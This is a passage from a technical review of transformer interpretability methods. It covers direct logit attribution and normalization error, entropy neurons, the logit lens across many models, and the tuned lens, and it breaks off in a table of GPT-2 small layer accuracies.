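| Model | Fine-tuned, normalization kept | Fine-tuned, normalization removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

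An increase in loss of 0.025 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 2.5% lower. Longer training did not close the gap. The altered XL model also failed badly on rare inputs. On another dataset, its median loss stayed close to the original model's, but three sequences out of 10,000 raised its average loss to 130. Those sequences contained characters, such as tabs, that were absent from its fine-tuning data.

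Heimersheim took the small drop in performance as evidence that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behaviour. This evidence is indirect because the models could adapt during fine-tuning, and they did change internally. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token normally grows to several times the length of the others, but it does not in the version without normalization.

### DLA against the direct effect

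Baroni and colleagues then measured the error itself. They ran 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens through three versions of GPT-2 Small and computed two numbers for each attention head, both for the logit of the correct next token. One was its DLA. The other was its direct effect with a recomputed scale, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final state and applying the final normalization again. They summarized the gap with the normalized mean absolute error:

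$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times 100\%.$$

| Version of GPT-2 Small | NMAE | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, normalization kept | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, normalization removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The error is zero by algebra because, without a variable divisor, the output step is linear apart from a constant, and subtracting a component changes the logit by exactly its DLA. The intervals for the other two versions overlap widely, so there is no clear sign that fine-tuning itself increased the error.

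The 49% figure depends on two choices in the measurement. Subtracting a head's whole output amounts to replacing it with zero, which tends to disturb the divisor more than replacing it with an average. The figure also concerns single logits. From the formula for the direct effect, the error is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)-\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \Big(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho'}\Big)\big(z-\mathrm{DLA}(c)\big).$$

A constant shared by all the logits is part of $z$ and adds to this error, but it cancels in a logit difference. The error for logit differences could therefore be quite different from 49%.

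### What the average error implies about rankings

Researchers often use DLA to rank heads, but an average error of 49% does not show how often the ranking is wrong. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 2 and 1. DLA values of 3 and 1.5 give an NMAE of 50% and the correct order. Values of 1.25 and 1.75 also give an NMAE of 50%, but they reverse the order. Large effects also dominate the average, so the NMAE could be low even if the estimates for the many heads with small effects are poor.

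If removing any head changed the divisor by the same factor, the direct effect would be an increasing function of DLA, and the two rankings would agree. In practice the factor differs from head to head. Baroni and colleagues also found that the size of the error was not consistently proportional to the size of the effect. That counts against a uniform rescaling, but they did not compare the rankings. A large lead in DLA is safer evidence of a larger direct effect than a small lead, particularly if removing either head would barely change the divisor.

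Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank heads in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They want to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer does not appear there word for word. They score each head by projecting its output onto the answer's row of the unembedding, without any final normalization. They argue that the normalization rescales every head's output by about the same amount at a given step, so leaving it out does not change the ranking within that step.

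Leaving out the frozen divisor doesn't change the ranking of heads at a single step, because the divisor is the same for every head. Leaving out the gains $\gamma$ can change the order, unless the unembedding has already absorbed them. Omitting the divisor can also change a ranking averaged over many steps, because steps with large final states then count for more. Ranking by recomputed direct effects would use a different divisor for each head, so the divisor couldn't be ignored there either.

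Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching. The two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The final normalization cannot explain all of this disagreement, because patching a head also changes what later layers compute.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the divisor. We can show this in the toy model by adding a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores. Without the neuron's write, the final state is (0.5, 1.5, 0), the divisor is 0.913, and B's logit exceeds A's by 1.10, which gives odds of 3 to 1. If the neuron writes (0, 0, 2), the divisor rises to 1.472 and B's lead shrinks to 0.68, or odds of about 2 to 1. The neuron makes the model less confident without changing its prediction, even though its DLA is zero for both tokens.

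*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons of this kind in the last MLP layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The paper calls them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons have large output weights and write almost exclusively into those dimensions.

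Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in loss twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, fixing the divisor removed most of the change in loss.

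The result for random neurons is more reassuring about DLA than the 49% for heads, but the two are hard to compare because single neurons usually write much less to the residual stream than heads do. Stolfo and colleagues also used an average as the replacement, and they measured the loss, which does not change when the same constant is added to every logit.

The models without normalization provide a further test of the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three top confidence neurons in the original, fine-tuned and normalization-free versions of GPT-2 Medium. In the original, ablating all three lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalization, neither number changed. (GPT-2 XL was an exception even before any alteration, as ablating its top three moved confidence in the opposite direction.)

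The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the change. When Baroni and colleagues ablated those neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept its normalization, its entropy matched that of the version without normalization, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

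In the altered models, these neurons still had large weights and wrote to the same dimensions, so the weights alone do not show whether such a neuron has any effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that models have nearly the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with similar weights, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. The result from the altered models weakens this argument, since the same neurons could still be active to a different degree after post-training.

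### Other sources of error in linear methods

Normalization was also a suspect in the errors of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every vector it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the results from one derivative:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot\big(a(x_{\text{clean}})-a(x_{\text{corr}})\big),$$

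where $f$ is the measured output, $a$ is the internal vector, and the two inputs are the prompt that supplies the vector (clean) and the one that receives it (corrupted).

The output of the final normalization does not depend on the length of the state, so the derivative along the state's own direction is zero, even if a large change in that direction would matter. In the toy example, the derivative predicts an effect of 3.22 for H, which is further from the recomputed effect of 1.05 than the DLA value of 2.68 is.

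Baroni and colleagues therefore expected attribution patching to improve once the normalization was removed. They tested it on 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. On their scale, where positive values mean a smaller error without normalization, the average across layers was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement. Attention and the MLPs are also nonlinear, and the effect of a patch in an early layer passes through many of them. DLA avoids this problem because it follows only the direct path to the output.

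### Later work on removing normalization

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model, which increased its loss by only 0.0087. The model's attention used sparsemax, which sets many weights to exactly zero, instead of softmax.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, faded out the selected normalizations together instead of one at a time, and reached losses similar to those of Baroni and colleagues on all four sizes of GPT-2. They also showed that the final normalization is the hardest to remove because it prevents a model from reducing its loss by making the final state longer. Once it is gone, lengthening the state raises the model's confidence in every prediction that is already right, so training keeps increasing the logits unless a penalty limits them. Their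 most stable models kept the final normalization and removed the others. DLA is no more exact in those models than in ordinary ones, because its exactness depends on the final divisor, which they still have.

Both papers use models of GPT-2 scale or smaller, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that they trained models from scratch only up to 30 million parameters. The 49% figure comes from GPT-2 Small alone. The error formula also applies to RMSNorm models such as Llama and Qwen, but how much removing a head changes the divisor has to be measured in each model.

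### Which direct effect to use

The literature uses "direct effect" in two ways. Stolfo and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, hold the divisor fixed, and under that definition DLA has no error relative to a zero baseline. Baroni and colleagues let the divisor change. Their 49% therefore measures the difference between the two definitions, and whether it counts as an error in DLA depends on the question being asked.

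Freezing the normalization scale is the right choice for decomposing the logit of a finished run, because the terms add up to the logit. This is still common practice. For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) fixes the scale at its value in the run and calls this an approximation, although the decomposition is exact for that run.

Predicting what would happen without the component requires recomputing the scale, since the real model would recompute it. The prediction then also depends on what replaces the component, because zero and an average change the scale by different amounts.

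Freezing the scale also helps in ablation experiments that look for responses in specific later heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 small for backup heads, which contribute more after other heads have been ablated. Its score ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time in the ordinary model and 98.3% with the scales frozen. Freezing preserved 81% of the growth in the backup heads' contributions, so most of that growth was a real response rather than a side effect of rescaling.

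Studying confidence requires both numbers, because only comparing them reveals a neuron that acts through the divisor. Such a neuron has a large effect when the scale is recomputed and almost none when it is frozen.

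## Readouts compared across layers and models

Researchers can calculate the error from the final normalization exactly for any finished run. The shared-basis assumption is harder to check because no one knows in advance what an intermediate state should decode to. The easiest way to gather evidence is to apply the plain logit lens to many layers of many models and see where the readouts make sense.

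### GPT-2 and the disappearing input

GPT-2 is the favourable case for the logit lens. *interpreting GPT* tracked each layer's top tokens and the rank its readout gave to the model's eventual top guess. By the middle layers, that guess was usually among the leading candidates. The readouts progressed from nonsense to rough and then good guesses, but with gaps. Some early readouts were unrelated words such as "Garland". When a text repeated itself, readouts from the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern even after several repetitions.

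GPT-2 embeds and scores tokens with the same matrix, so applying the logit lens to the raw embedding roughly returns the input token. After the first layer, that token was no longer among the top guesses.

The first plots exaggerated how abrupt this was, and the formula for the KL divergence shows why. Let $p_0$ be the readout of the embedding, $p_\ell$ the readout after layer $\ell$, $p_L$ the model's output and $x$ the current token. Because $p_0$ gives $x$ nearly all the probability,

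$$\mathrm{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_t p_L(t)\log\frac{p_L(t)}{p_0(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\ell)\approx-\log p_\ell(x).$$

The original plots showed the first quantity. It is very large because $p_0$ gives almost no probability to the tokens that the model later predicts, and nearly any less confident readout would score far better, whatever it contained. The second quantity measures how much probability the readout still gives the input token. In the post, the first quantity went far above 30 at the input, while the second never reached 30. A readout that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would score 10.8 on the second.

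The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the early layers had not simply discarded it. How well it was preserved depended on context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed quite differently across layers. In the text that repeats "when people say plasma", the first "plasma" was preserved strikingly well. Nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 might preserve rare tokens to copy later, but noted that "G" and "PT" were preserved poorly at their first appearance in another passage.

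The second "plasma" reaches the top of the lens's ranking only in the last layers, but the model may still have had the word stored at an earlier position. An attention head can copy the word from its first occurrence at any depth, and until one does, the state at the later position need not contain it. The lens reads one position at a time, so it cannot show what the model has stored at other positions.

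### Models on which the lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open family modelled on GPT-3, and found that it extracted little of use there. A modified version worked much better on some models. It keeps the last layer and skips only the ones in between:

$$\mathrm{lens}^{\mathrm{ext}}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $F_L(h_\ell)$ is what the last layer adds when it receives $h_\ell$ as its input. If a model converts its state to the output basis mainly in the last layer, keeping that layer should make earlier states readable.

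Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that keeping the last layer in the readout was only a partial remedy. When they ran GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, on the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, this readout gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. That example covers a single passage, but their measurements on much larger samples also showed problems with the plain lens.

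The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. The resulting grid can look correct because it is full of real words from the text, but these are the current tokens, not predictions of the next ones. Like GPT-2, both models use the same matrix to embed and score tokens, so an input token at the top suggests that the original embedding still dominates the state. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's input token drops from the top after one layer.

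### A predictable bias

A lens may return sensible words and still give systematically wrong probabilities. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item $v$ over many positions in many texts, once for the model's output $p$ and once for the readout $q_\ell$:

$$\bar p(v)=\mathbb{E}\,[p(v)],\qquad \bar q_\ell(v)=\mathbb{E}\,[q_\ell(v)],\qquad \mathrm{bias}_\ell=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell).$$

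The averaging removes everything specific to a context, so the bias measures only how much the lens and the model differ in the overall probability they give each word. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, using the version of the lens that keeps the last layer, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. A bias of 4 bits means that, on a geometric average over the words the model tends to predict, the lens gives them a sixteenth of the probability that the model does, and 5 bits means a thirty-second. On the same measure, the output of Pythia 160M differs from that of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

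This matters for anyone who reads the sequence of readouts as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. Write $b_\ell(v)$ for a rational agent's probability of $v$ after step $\ell$. The agent already takes into account everything it knows at that step, so its expected next belief must equal its present one:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,b_{\ell+1}(v)\mid \text{what is known at step } \ell\,]=b_\ell(v).$$

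Suppose a lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.1% at layer 12, while the final output gives it 4%. Anyone who knew this could profit on average by betting on "the" at the layer 12 odds. Belrose and colleagues conclude that biased readouts cannot be treated as rational belief updating.

The argument rules out reading the lens probabilities as calibrated beliefs, but it does not show that the states lack information. A readout with a constant error can still be informative, and the error could come from the lens, which ignores whatever constant the later layers add. Low bias would not show that a lens works either. A readout that returned the overall word frequencies at every position would have zero bias but provide no information about the text.

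### Drifting covariance and outlier dimensions

Belrose and colleagues also looked for changes of basis in the states themselves. For each layer of Pythia 12B they computed the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the state varies and which entries vary together. They compared the matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers with a cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}, \qquad \langle A,B\rangle_F=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}.$$

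The result depended heavily on two outlier dimensions, introduced at layer 4, whose variance is large enough to dominate the covariance. With these removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from those just before it, which is a problem for the lens because the unembedding is trained to read final-layer states.

Outlier dimensions can distort a readout even when the other entries don't change. A state in Pythia 12B has 5,120 entries. If two had size 100 and the rest had size 1, the final normalization would divide every entry by about 2.2, so the ordinary entries would count less than half as much as they would without the outliers. The outliers also add terms to the logits, and if the outliers are roughly constant across contexts, these terms push up the same tokens in every context. If later layers removed the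 outliers, the lens would show both effects at the middle layers, but the model's output would show neither.

Covariance is an indirect test of a shared basis because it measures the directions in which the states vary, but not what those directions represent. Two layers could have identical covariances and still use the same directions to represent different things. Drift in the covariance is therefore good evidence against a fully shared basis, but similar covariances are weaker evidence for one.

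### A correct count that the lens misses

The models above date from 2023 or earlier. A newer case is counting, which current open models still do badly under some conditions. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B passages with questions such as how many cats appear in them. Linear probes that read the average of the states at every mention of the animal recovered the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of up to 0.997.

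The lens, applied to the same averaged states and restricted to the numbers 1 to 20, gave the right count for at most 23.4% of 500 prompts. The prompts used six equally common counts, so always giving the same one would score about 17%. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, lens accuracy peaked at 41.6% in layer 26, compared with 38.6% for the model's own output.

Garcia compares an $R^2$ of 0.997 with an accuracy of 23.4%, which overstates the contrast because the two scales differ. The averaged states are also artificial, since no single position holds them. The probe score was already 0.977 at the first layer, which suggests that some of it may come from a simple correlate of the count. A better comparison uses the last token, where a probe at layer 2 gave the right count for 96% of test prompts with answers from 1 to 9.

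Garcia's explanation is geometric. The probes' directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.016 with the unembedding rows of number tokens, no more than random directions would have. A probe for the token that the model was about to predict scored 0.115, so directions for what the model does output can align much better. But cosines with individual rows are a weak test, because the differences between rows determine which digit gets the highest logit. The rows for the digits 1 to 9 have an average cosine of 0.735 with each other, and a state that aligns with their common part raises all nine logits without favouring any digit.

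Retraining nine rows of the unembedding, one per digit, gives more direct support. It raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among those digits. The states that reach the output therefore contain usable information about the count that the original unembedding doesn't pick up. (In free generation the retrained rows scored 0%, so they were no cure for bad counting.)

The lens's readouts matched the model's eventual answer much better than they matched what the states contained. On prompts that the model answered correctly, the lens found the right count in 15.5 of the 36 layers on average, compared with 2.4 on prompts that the model got wrong.

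### Models that reuse their layers

Depth-recurrent models pass the state through the same few layers repeatedly, which lets researchers compare readouts from one layer across many repetitions. Huginn-3.5B runs two opening layers, then a loop of four layers called R1 to R4, and finally two closing layers called the coda. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it with 16 repetitions on arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2". They decoded every state with both the logit lens and the coda lens, which first sends the state through the two closing layers.

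The two decoders disagreed completely about R4. In one example, the logit lens returned "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same state. At R1, the logit lens instead gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". Across 100 questions, this pattern recurred in every repetition, so the rank of the final answer jumped up and down instead of improving smoothly. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to judge the lens separately for each layer.

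The coda's layers contain attention and can compute something new, so the coda lens does not simply show what a state holds. It is still the natural choice for R4, because in normal use the coda receives R4's state after the last repetition, while the model never applies the unembedding to that state directly. R4's output has to suit both R1 and the coda, which may also be why R4 differs from its neighbours.

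The disagreement affects the larger question of whether Huginn works through intermediate results silently. If it does, one would expect 6 to rise before 7 in the readouts for "2*3+1". Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 67 questions that the model answered correctly, using the logit lens at R3 and the coda lens at R4. The intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few repetitions, with the final answer ahead most of the time. Around the sixth repetition, the order reversed in most examples. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but they don't rule it out.

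*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is mainly about a trained-model readout called the J-lens, but it also reports plain readouts from Ouro-2.6B, a model with a different training method. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, and its training applied the unembedding to the state at the end of every loop, not just the last. At the ends of the first three loops, the readouts had KL divergences from the output of 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). One layer before the end of the final loop, the divergence was 0.8 nats, and the top token matched the output only 71% of the time.

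A state 48 layers from the output was thus easier to read than a state one layer from it. Training can explain this, though distance from the output can't, because the loss acted directly on the first state and not on the second. Huginn is a partial exception, since the lens decodes numbers from R1, R2 and R3 even though training never applied the unembedding to them.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

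The best-known claim based on the logit lens is that language models think in English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations to compare their probabilities directly. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese.

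In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English word "flower" had noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. This pattern held in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for both translation and filling in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

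Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 translates its input into English. They measured how closely a state $h$ lines up with the unembedding rows, relative to how closely the rows line up with each other:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_t \cos^2\!\big(h,W_U[t]\big)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2\!\big(W_U[s],W_U[t]\big)}.$$

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the token energy $E(h)$ stayed near 20% for the first 70 of the 80 layers, including those where English dominated the readout, and then rose to about 30% as Chinese took over. Most of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore lay in directions that have little effect on the logits. The softmax hides this because it turns a small lead in logits into a large lead in probability. They interpret this to mean that the model works with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

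Later papers describe this result in conflicting ways. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports it as confirmation that English serves as an internal pivot for reasoning. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, cite it as evidence for a language-neutral space and argue against that view. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate readouts. In Mandarin sentences, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs but, in Llama and Aya, much less often for grammatical words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar also found that vectors computed from English text steered the models' output better than vectors computed from text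 in the output language.

Activation patching supports a language-neutral component. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B by copying states from a prompt asking for "book" in Italian into one asking for "lemon" in Chinese. Patching the last position in the early layers changed nothing. From layer 12 the model answered "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and from about layer 16 it answered "libro" (Italian for "book"). So the output language was determined at an earlier layer than the concept. In a second experiment, replacing a concept's states with their average over several languages improved translation. That would be surprising if each language had its own incompatible version of the concept. It is compatible with Wendler and colleagues' earlier proposal of a shared concept that lies closer to English words.

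Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar order in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model. They took a prompt that the model translates well into English and copied its last state into a prompt that the model translates badly into another language. At layer 16 this switched the output toward English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The meaning of the sentence began to transfer at layer 17. In a reading test, patching in the state for the right passage gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, whereas a state for another passage left accuracy at chance. The source prompts in the translation comparison asked for English, so the comparison is better evidence that language and content are separate than that English is the default. Qian and Scherrer report that the logit lens broadly agrees with their patching results, but the English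 signal cannot be an English draft of the answer, because it works equally well when it comes from an unrelated sentence.

The choice of readout also affects how much English appears. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same states. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction, both decode a state into words. The third method compares the state with clusters of states from texts in each language. On exam questions with no fixed set of possible continuations, the logit lens gave English the most weight, while the other two favoured the language of the task. The gap was wide for Llama-3.1 and smaller for Apertus, a more multilingual model.

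None of the three methods is neutral. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match a Chinese output could remove the English stage they were looking for. The text used for such training also affects the result. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded the same Qwen3.5-9B state as "London" with a correction fitted on English text and as "伦敦" (Chinese for London) with one fitted on Chinese text. A state can also cluster with Turkish states without containing the next Turkish word.

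The language of an intermediate readout may predict little about the language of the output. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the lens to Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking at the first token of their reasoning. Qwen-3's readouts shifted toward English earlier than those of the other two models, which gave Japanese tokens high probability from the early layers. The paper infers that Japanese reasoning is more than a surface effect, though it calls the lens evidence suggestive rather than causal. But Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar readouts through most of their layers and diverged only at the end, where Swallow shifted toward English and CAT-Thinking shifted away from it.

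The English readouts have appeared in many models, most strongly in those trained mostly on English. They show that intermediate states often have larger dot products with English words than with their translations. Calling this "thinking in English" would also require evidence that later computation depends on the English words themselves, but the patching results suggest instead that language and meaning have separate signals.

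### What observation alone can establish

Sensible readouts are evidence that a layer shares a basis with the output, because they would be unlikely otherwise. If the layer used an unrelated basis, its top token would be a nearly arbitrary choice from tens of thousands, and fitting words would rarely appear across a passage. The evidence is stronger when someone decides in advance what counts as fitting, as Wendler and colleagues did with their word pairs, than when a reader picks meaningful cells out of a large grid. It applies only to the content that appeared in the readouts, since a layer may share a basis with the output for ordinary words but not for counts.

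A nonsensical readout is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. The information may be in a direction that barely affects the unembedding's output, as with Qwen's counts, or in a form meant for another layer, as with Huginn's R4. It may also be missing at that point, and the lens by itself can't separate these cases. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, cautiously uses the lens only in the last ten layers, where the readouts were legible, and treats it as a measure of what can be decoded.

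At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output step, so its agreement with the output there is no evidence that earlier readouts are meaningful. A curve that compares readouts with the final output must end at zero divergence even if every earlier readout was meaningless. If the last few layers add little, the curve will also approach zero just before the end, and readers can easily mistake this smooth convergence for a prediction gradually forming. Models differ in how early their readouts become accurate, and Ouro shows that even the readout from the layer just before the output can be a poor guide to the final prediction.

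## What a trained correction shows about the assumption

When a layer's readout is nonsensical, the layer may use a different basis, later layers may add a constant, or the model may not have computed the answer yet. Training a correction for each layer helps tell these causes apart. Belrose and colleagues built such a correction, the tuned lens, in 2023, after the plain lens had failed on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT.

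### Building the tuned lens

The first step is an offset, a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which replaces the zero that the logit lens puts in place of the later updates:

$$\mathrm{offset}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The offset corrects an error that is the same for every input. It cannot undo a change of basis, because it moves every state by the same amount. The second step therefore adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

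$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ define an affine map, called the translator for layer $\ell$. The same translator applies to every position in every text, and the model's weights, including the unembedding, stay fixed.

Training adjusts the translator to minimize the KL divergence between the model's output $p$ and the tuned readout $q_\ell$, averaged over many positions:

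$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big].$$

The target in this formula is the model's own output, not the true next token. If the true token were the target, the translator could lower its loss by using any information in the state that helps predict that token, including information the model doesn't use. In Garcia's counting experiment, for example, retraining nine rows of the unembedding recovered counts that Qwen itself failed to report. With the model's output as the target, the translator can't lower its loss by predicting the true token more accurately than the model.

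Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, which makes the tuned lens the same as the logit lens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes this starting point as a control and confirms that untrained translators reproduce the logit lens. Many implementations write the map as $h + Wh + b$ with $W$ starting at zero, so that weight decay pulls the map toward the logit lens.

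Training the translators takes modest compute. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer, but that took many more steps and often ended with higher perplexity.

### Results on the models of 2023

Belrose and colleagues evaluated translators on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of held-out text. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family they tried. On BLOOM 560M, it did better whether or not the readout kept the model's last layer. Its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models.

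On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias fell sharply too. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the training objective almost guarantees it. Suppose the lens could add a separate constant $c_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. The derivative of the loss would then be

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_v}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big] = \mathbb{E}[q_\ell(v)] - \mathbb{E}[p(v)],$$

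which is zero exactly when the average readout matches the average output. A translator has fewer free constants than that, and they pass through the normalization, so the match is only approximate. But training would push the bias toward zero even if the state held no information at all.

Perplexity is a harder test. A readout that ignored the state could do no better than return the average output $\bar p$ everywhere, and its loss would be

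$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)],$$

where $H$ is entropy. Only a loss below this value shows that the translator is using the state. The usual comparison with the logit lens sets a lower bar, because a logit lens with a large bias can do worse than a constant.

The tuned readouts improve steadily with depth. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that the model refines a prediction layer by layer, but the readouts would also improve in a network that didn't. For example, an image classifier might detect edges, then curves, then eyes, then faces. A trained readout would predict the class more accurately at each stage, even though none of the early stages contains a preliminary prediction of the class.

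Two further measurements support the idea of gradual refinement without using a lens. In Pythia 6.9B, each layer's update pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but random vectors of the same dimension would give much smaller values. Replacing any single layer except the first with the identity barely changed the model's perplexity. Both results suggest that the layers make many small, helpful updates in a format that neighbouring layers share, but they don't show that this format consists of next-token predictions.

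### Moving translators between layers and models

If each layer had an unrelated basis, a translator trained on one layer should fail on the next. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying each translator to every other layer and recording how much its loss rose. The loss rose only slightly for nearby layers, and rose more where the covariances of the two layers' states differed more. The Spearman (rank) correlation between the rise in loss and covariance similarity was −0.78.

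Greater drift in covariance therefore goes with a worse readout. Part of this correlation may come from distance, since layers far apart tend to have both dissimilar covariances and high penalties. Translators trained on layers with the two outlier dimensions also did worse on earlier layers without them than translators transferred in the opposite direction.

The translators also transferred to a fine-tuned model. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA 13B's translators with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, LLaMA's translators raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte, and on conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning apparently barely changed the parts of the state that the lens uses.

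Neither result shows how much the matrices matter, because an offset that makes common words the default prediction would transfer well between layers and between related models, whatever basis each layer used.

### Layer by layer in GPT-2 small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) is mainly about the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, but it also reports both lenses' accuracy at every layer on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. A readout counts as correct when its top token is the true next token, so the last row is the model's own accuracy. Layer 0 is the first layer.

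| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| Layer 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 5.8 |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.7 |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 |
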